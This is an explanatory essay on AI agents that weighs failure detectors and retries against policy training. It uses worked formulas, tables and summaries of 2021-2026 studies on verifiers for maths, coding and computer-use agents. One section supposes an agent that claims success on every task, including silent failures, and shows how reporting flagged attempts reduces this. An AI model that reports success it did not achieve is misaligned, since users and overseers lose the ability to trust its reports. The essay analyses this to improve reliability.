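Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks (p = 0.6), and a check flags 80% of its failures (d = 0.8) and 10% of its successes (f = 0.1). The agent retries each flagged task, succeeding on 20% of those it had failed (q = 0.2) and 90% of those it had completed correctly (r = 0.9). In 1,000 tasks, the check flags 320 of the 400 failures, and the retry fixes 64 of them. The check also flags 60 of the 600 successes, and the retry turns 6 of them into failures. The net gain is 58 tasks, which raises the success rate by 5.8 percentage points. If q and r are both 0.6, the retry fixes 192 tasks and turns 24 successes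 into failures, a gain of 16.8 points.

The larger gain depends on every task being equally hard, so that a retry has a 60% chance of success whatever happened the first time. Suppose the agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at the other half only 20% of the time. Its success rate is still 60%, but all of its failures come from the hard half, so q is 0.2 and r is about 0.87.

Real tasks look more like this second case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed recorded answers by Llama-3-8B to 128 competition maths problems. On average, the model solved a problem on 27% of tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Using the measured success rate for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

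If a retry starts afresh and the check works equally well on every task, the formula simplifies to

gain = (d − f) × average of p(1 − p) over all tasks

Here p is the agent's chance of success at each task. Tasks that the agent always or never completes add nothing to the average, so retries help only with tasks it sometimes completes. A check that also explains the failure can help more than retries alone, because the explanation gives the agent a reason to act differently.

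In the first example, the agent's ability to fix failures limits the gain more than its ability to detect them. A perfect detector with no false alarms would raise the gain from 5.8 points to 8, because the retry would still fix only a fifth of the failures. Doubling q to 0.4 with the original detector would raise it to 12.2 points. This fits the recovery experiments, in which agents often couldn't undo an error even when they knew about it. Raising first-attempt success from 60% to 70% would add 8.3 points to the final success rate, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would add 0.8. However, these changes may take very different amounts of resources.

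*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar retry with GPT-5.5 on Tau2-Bench and AppWorld tasks. In its system, SelfSuite, the agent's own model writes one to three judges for each service, using only public material such as the service's policy document. The judges examine the state of the environment after an attempt, and if they reject the attempt, the agent tries once more. The second result replaces the first only if it passes or scores clearly higher, so a false alarm does less harm than in the formula.

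After adjustment with a few labelled tasks, these judges caught 47% to 87% of failed attempts, depending on the service, and wrongly rejected 23% to 26% of successful ones. Retries raised the success rate by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. The largest gain was on the phone company's tasks, where the judges missed the fewest failures. If first attempts there succeeded about 70% of the time, as in another run, roughly a fifth of the detected failures succeeded on retry, which is close to the lower value of q above.

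### Stopping instead of retrying

Detection can also help when the agent can't repair anything. Suppose the agent from the first example used to claim success every time but now stops and tells the user whenever the check flags an attempt. Silent failures, the ones it doesn't report, fall from 40% of tasks to 8%. Without a check, it would need a 92% success rate to have so few.

The two agents are not equally useful, though. In 1,000 tasks, the 92% agent completes 920. The checked agent reports success on 620, of which 540 succeeded and 80 failed silently. It reports the other 380 as failed, although 60 of those succeeded. Its reports of success are right 87% of the time, compared with 92% for the other agent. Detection greatly reduces silent failures, but somebody still has to do the tasks that the agent hands back.

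In Iyengar's analysis, a coding agent with one attempt per bug fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. When a language-model verifier had to approve each fix, the share fell to 25.1%, so the verifier must have rejected about 23% of the correct fixes. This score treats a rejected attempt and a wrong fix as equally bad, so it gives no credit for the wrong fixes that the verifier stopped. A developer who would otherwise have used one of those fixes might well prefer to have the verifier.

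Whether to use a verifier depends on how many attempts the agent has. SPLIT, Iyengar's method for dividing a budget, uses no verifier when the agent has one attempt at a bug, a lenient verifier when it has two, and a stricter one when it has four or more.

### What changes as the agent improves

The next table keeps d, f, q and r at their values from the first example and changes only the success rate of first attempts.

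| First-attempt success | Change from one retry | Silent failures without and with reports | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +5.8 points | 40% → 8% | 16% |
| 80% | +2.4 points | 20% → 4% | 33% |
| 95% | −0.15 points | 5% → 1% | 70% |

At 95%, the retry spoils slightly more tasks than it fixes. This is because the table assumes that retrying a successful task still ruins it one time in ten, for example by changing an alarm clock setting that was already correct. Restarting from a clean copy of the phone would avoid this loss if d is higher than f. Reporting still prevents four fifths of silent failures at every success rate, but at 95% most reported failures are false alarms, and people may start to ignore the reports.

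A stronger policy therefore makes detection less necessary if the detector stays equally good, but the detector may get worse as the policy improves. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on a basic set of tests and a more thorough one. The basic tests caught 98.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but only 69% of those by GPT-4o.

A drop in failure detection could stop a better policy from reducing silent failures. If training raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 80%, but its detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the agent still fails silently on 8% of tasks.

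Verifiers that produce a score are easier to correct. Iyengar tested 19 of them on wrong maths answers from a weaker and a stronger model. At a fixed threshold, 16 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that each verifier accepted 90% of either model's correct answers, only 9 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance. A trainer should therefore measure the detector again whenever the policy changes.

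### Counting the costs

A better policy costs more to train but not necessarily more to run. A detector adds to the running cost because it checks every task, and each alarm leads to a retry or interrupts a person.

In the first example, the agent makes 380 retries per 1,000 tasks and gains 58 successes. If a check takes a fifth as much work as an attempt, each extra success takes as much work as 10 attempts, or about 3.5 attempts if q and r are both 0.6. Without checks or retries, the same agent needs only 1.7 attempts per success, so each extra success takes more work than an ordinary one, particularly when retries seldom succeed.

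If the agent stops and reports, a check is worth its cost when

(1 − p)d × U > C + [(1 − p)d + pf] × I

Here U is the cost of an undetected failure, C the cost of a check and I the cost of interrupting a person. The formula assumes that a prompt report prevents the whole loss. If a check costs $0.10 and an interruption $1, then at a success rate of 60%, checking pays when an undetected failure costs more than $1.50. The threshold rises to about $5.90 at 95% and $26 at 99%. For a very reliable phone agent, checking the alarm may be worthwhile before a flight but not on an ordinary morning.

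For agents that operate a screen, the check itself can be resource-intensive. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes why it is difficult to check the same final state several times. Restoring a saved copy of the machine is slow and takes up storage, and replaying the agent's actions may lead to a different state. The proposed solution lets the verifier inspect files and websites but not change anything, so it can run several checks in a row without a reset.

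Training can also reduce the number of tokens that checks use. VeriCUA, the verifier that Wang and colleagues trained to look for missing evidence, used 48% to 60% fewer tokens for its inspections than GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. Its verdicts were also right more often, by an average of 5.4 points across three benchmarks. Even a version with 1 billion parameters agreed with the true outcomes more often than any prompted model.

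### Equal training steps or equal data

Researchers comparing detection with solving have held different resources equal. Chen and colleagues used the same number of training steps for both, and maths models trained only to verify solutions solved about as many problems as those trained only to solve them, but trainers can't infer from this result what to expect from agents.

The best-known comparison with equal data is older. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used 7,500 school maths problems in two ways:

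1. They fine-tuned a model on written solutions to the problems. In the test, it answered each question once.
2. They fine-tuned a model briefly, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to predict which ones reached the right answer. In the test, the model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and the system submitted the one with the highest score.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It didn't help when the training set was small, apparently because it memorised the answers.

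The two approaches had equal data, but the smaller model with its verifier used about seven times as much computing per question as the larger model, assuming that computing grows in proportion to model size and that scoring a solution takes as much computing as writing it. A large solver with a small verifier also did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which favours devoting more computing to the solver. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per question and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

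Asgari and colleagues come closest to an equal-data comparison for agents. They simulated an expert who labels ten attempts per service. They then used the labels either to adjust SelfSuite's judges or to improve the first attempts of Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a different system that keeps a written playbook of lessons, by giving it a better starting point.

| Use of the ten labels | Gain in success (95% confidence interval) | Final success rate |
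|---|---|---|
| Adjust SelfSuite's judges | 2.0 points (0.2 to 3.8) | 84.4% |
| Improve ACE's playbook | 2.8 points (−4.6 to 10.2) | 84.0% |

The result is effectively a tie, and neither gain is well established. Most of SelfSuite's gain came from AppWorld, where the labels did not change the judges. The unadjusted system used newly written judges in each repeat, so SelfSuite's gain may come from keeping one set of judges, or from chance. The two systems also had different starting points and running costs, and Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not equalise costs. Neither system changed the model's weights.

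### Equal computing at use

If a model can afford several attempts, it can use them without a verifier by submitting the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this kind of majority vote with a trained verifier that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The system can run the verifier several times on each solution and submit the one with the highest average score. Its cost, measured in solutions, is

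cost = S × (1 + λV)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The fine-tuned verifier's checks were twice as long as the solutions (λ = 2), so one solution with 32 checks took as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

When Singhi and colleagues counted all the computing, using Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, the verifier needed 8 times as much as the majority vote to match it and 128 times as much to gain 3.8%. With other models, it needed between 4 and 64 times as much to match the vote. The verifier looked efficient when they counted only solutions, since it matched the vote with a quarter as many.

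Verification was more useful on hard problems, where the right answer may be rare and lose the vote. On the AIME 2024 problems, the verifier almost doubled the success rate of majority voting but used 256 times as much computing. Training was worthwhile for those who wanted a verifier, because a fine-tuned one matched a prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the computing. None of these figures includes the computing used for training.

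Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a growing amount of compute between generating solutions and checking them. The number of solutions should grow in proportion to compute to the power 0.57, and the number of checks per solution in proportion to compute to the power 0.39. With 16 times the compute, that means about five times as many solutions and three times as many checks of each.

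Iyengar found that the value of extra checks depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, so nine checks per answer were hardly better than one. On a set of hard science questions, nine checks added 1.2 to 4.8 points with the number of answers held fixed. When each check used as much of the budget as an answer, nine checks were never the best use of the budget on either set.

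Agents can rarely use the majority vote that did so well in these experiments. Voting relies on counting matching answers, which is easy in maths, but an agent's attempts end in edited files or changed bookings, and two correct attempts may look quite different. A phone agent also can't set an alarm 128 times on the user's phone to collect votes. The results are therefore a weaker argument against detectors for agents than for maths models, although the resources needed for checking matter for both.

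### Agent studies without equal budgets

Studies of coding agents show that a verifier can be very useful when the agent makes several attempts. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent fixed 55.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% with eight attempts and a trained verifier to choose among them. With two other verifiers, it fixed only 59.4% and 59.6% in eight attempts, so the quality of the verifier made a difference of almost nine percentage points. But the study doesn't show how well the agent would have done if the same resources had gone into improving its policy.

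*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports gains from both failure detection and training on more data. Using a verifier to choose among 32 attempts added up to 7.9% for the smaller models and 4.5% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on 150,000 code changes instead of 4,000 raised its success rate from 42.1% to 49.1%. The gains are similar in size, but the developer pays for the extra training once and for the extra attempts on every bug. The verifier's smaller gain for the largest model fits the idea that stronger models benefit less from a verifier, although a single comparison can't establish that.

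GUI-Reflection's gains don't show whether failure detection beats a higher success rate either, because its training also taught the agent to avoid errors. None of these agent studies gives detection and policy training equal total budgets, and no other published study seems to.

A fair test would compare copies of the same agent. One copy would receive only policy training, another a trained detector and retries, and a third some of each. The researchers would count the labels, training, checks and retries each copy used, and report silent failures and false alarms as well as success.

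The choice also depends on how many tasks the agent will do after training. Suppose the training budget equals the cost of 100,000 attempts, and a check costs a fifth as much as an attempt. Over 10,000 tasks, the checks add 2% to that budget. Over a million tasks, they cost twice as much as the training, and policy training becomes more attractive.

### The gap between solving and checking

Extra attempts help only if the system can identify which one succeeded. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B eventually produced a right answer to 98% of the maths problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer for only about 43%. Some of the rare right answers may have been lucky guesses, so the gap between these figures probably overstates how much a good verifier could help.

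An imperfect check sets a limit that more attempts can't overcome. If an agent keeps trying until an attempt passes, and all tasks are equally hard, its success rate approaches

ceiling = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts (p = 0.6), and its detector catches 80% of failures (d = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of successes (f = 0.1), retrying flagged attempts can raise its success rate to at most 87%, however many attempts it makes. This ceiling drops to 76% if the agent always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds at the others 20% of the time, because many of the hard attempts that pass the detector are wrong. The trainer can raise the ceiling by improving the detector or the policy.

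Agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. SelfSuite would have completed another 0.3% to 4.6% of tasks, depending on the service, if it had always chosen the better of its two attempts. In one run with Claude Opus 4.8 on the phone company's tasks, this gap was 18.4 points, and the judges scored successful attempts no higher than failed ones.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents similar evidence from 36 command-line tasks, each with five attempts that included both successes and failures. A prompted model's scores for these attempts differed very little, with a median gap of 0.049 and a gap below 0.02 in 14 tasks. Scores this close can still rank the attempts correctly, but a small amount of noise could change the order.

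### The case for each

The case for policy training is strongest when an agent can't undo its mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person. Policy training can also improve recovery, since the same policy usually carries out the retry. If training raises p from 0.6 to 0.7 and q from 0.2 to 0.3, the final success rate rises from 65.8% to 76.5% with the same detector. Failure detection adds little when an agent is too weak to fix the failures it notices, or so strong that it rarely fails.

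Detection is most valuable when retrying takes few resources and often works, or when a silent failure does much more harm than an interruption. Operators can also add a separate detector to a model they can't retrain. Users can't tell which results to trust from a high success rate alone, which is a particular problem when they can't easily check the work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

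A trainer doesn't always have to choose between failure detection and a higher success rate, because a verifier can supply the reward for training the agent. When Wang and colleagues trained a computer-use agent with VeriCUA's verdicts as the reward, the number of tasks it solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 123 to 132 out of 280. On the 74 tasks that involved several applications, none of which appeared in the agent's training, the number rose from 13 to 17. Using the prompted verifier for the reward instead, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts to judge, worked almost as well. These figures don't account for the resources used to train VeriCUA, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.
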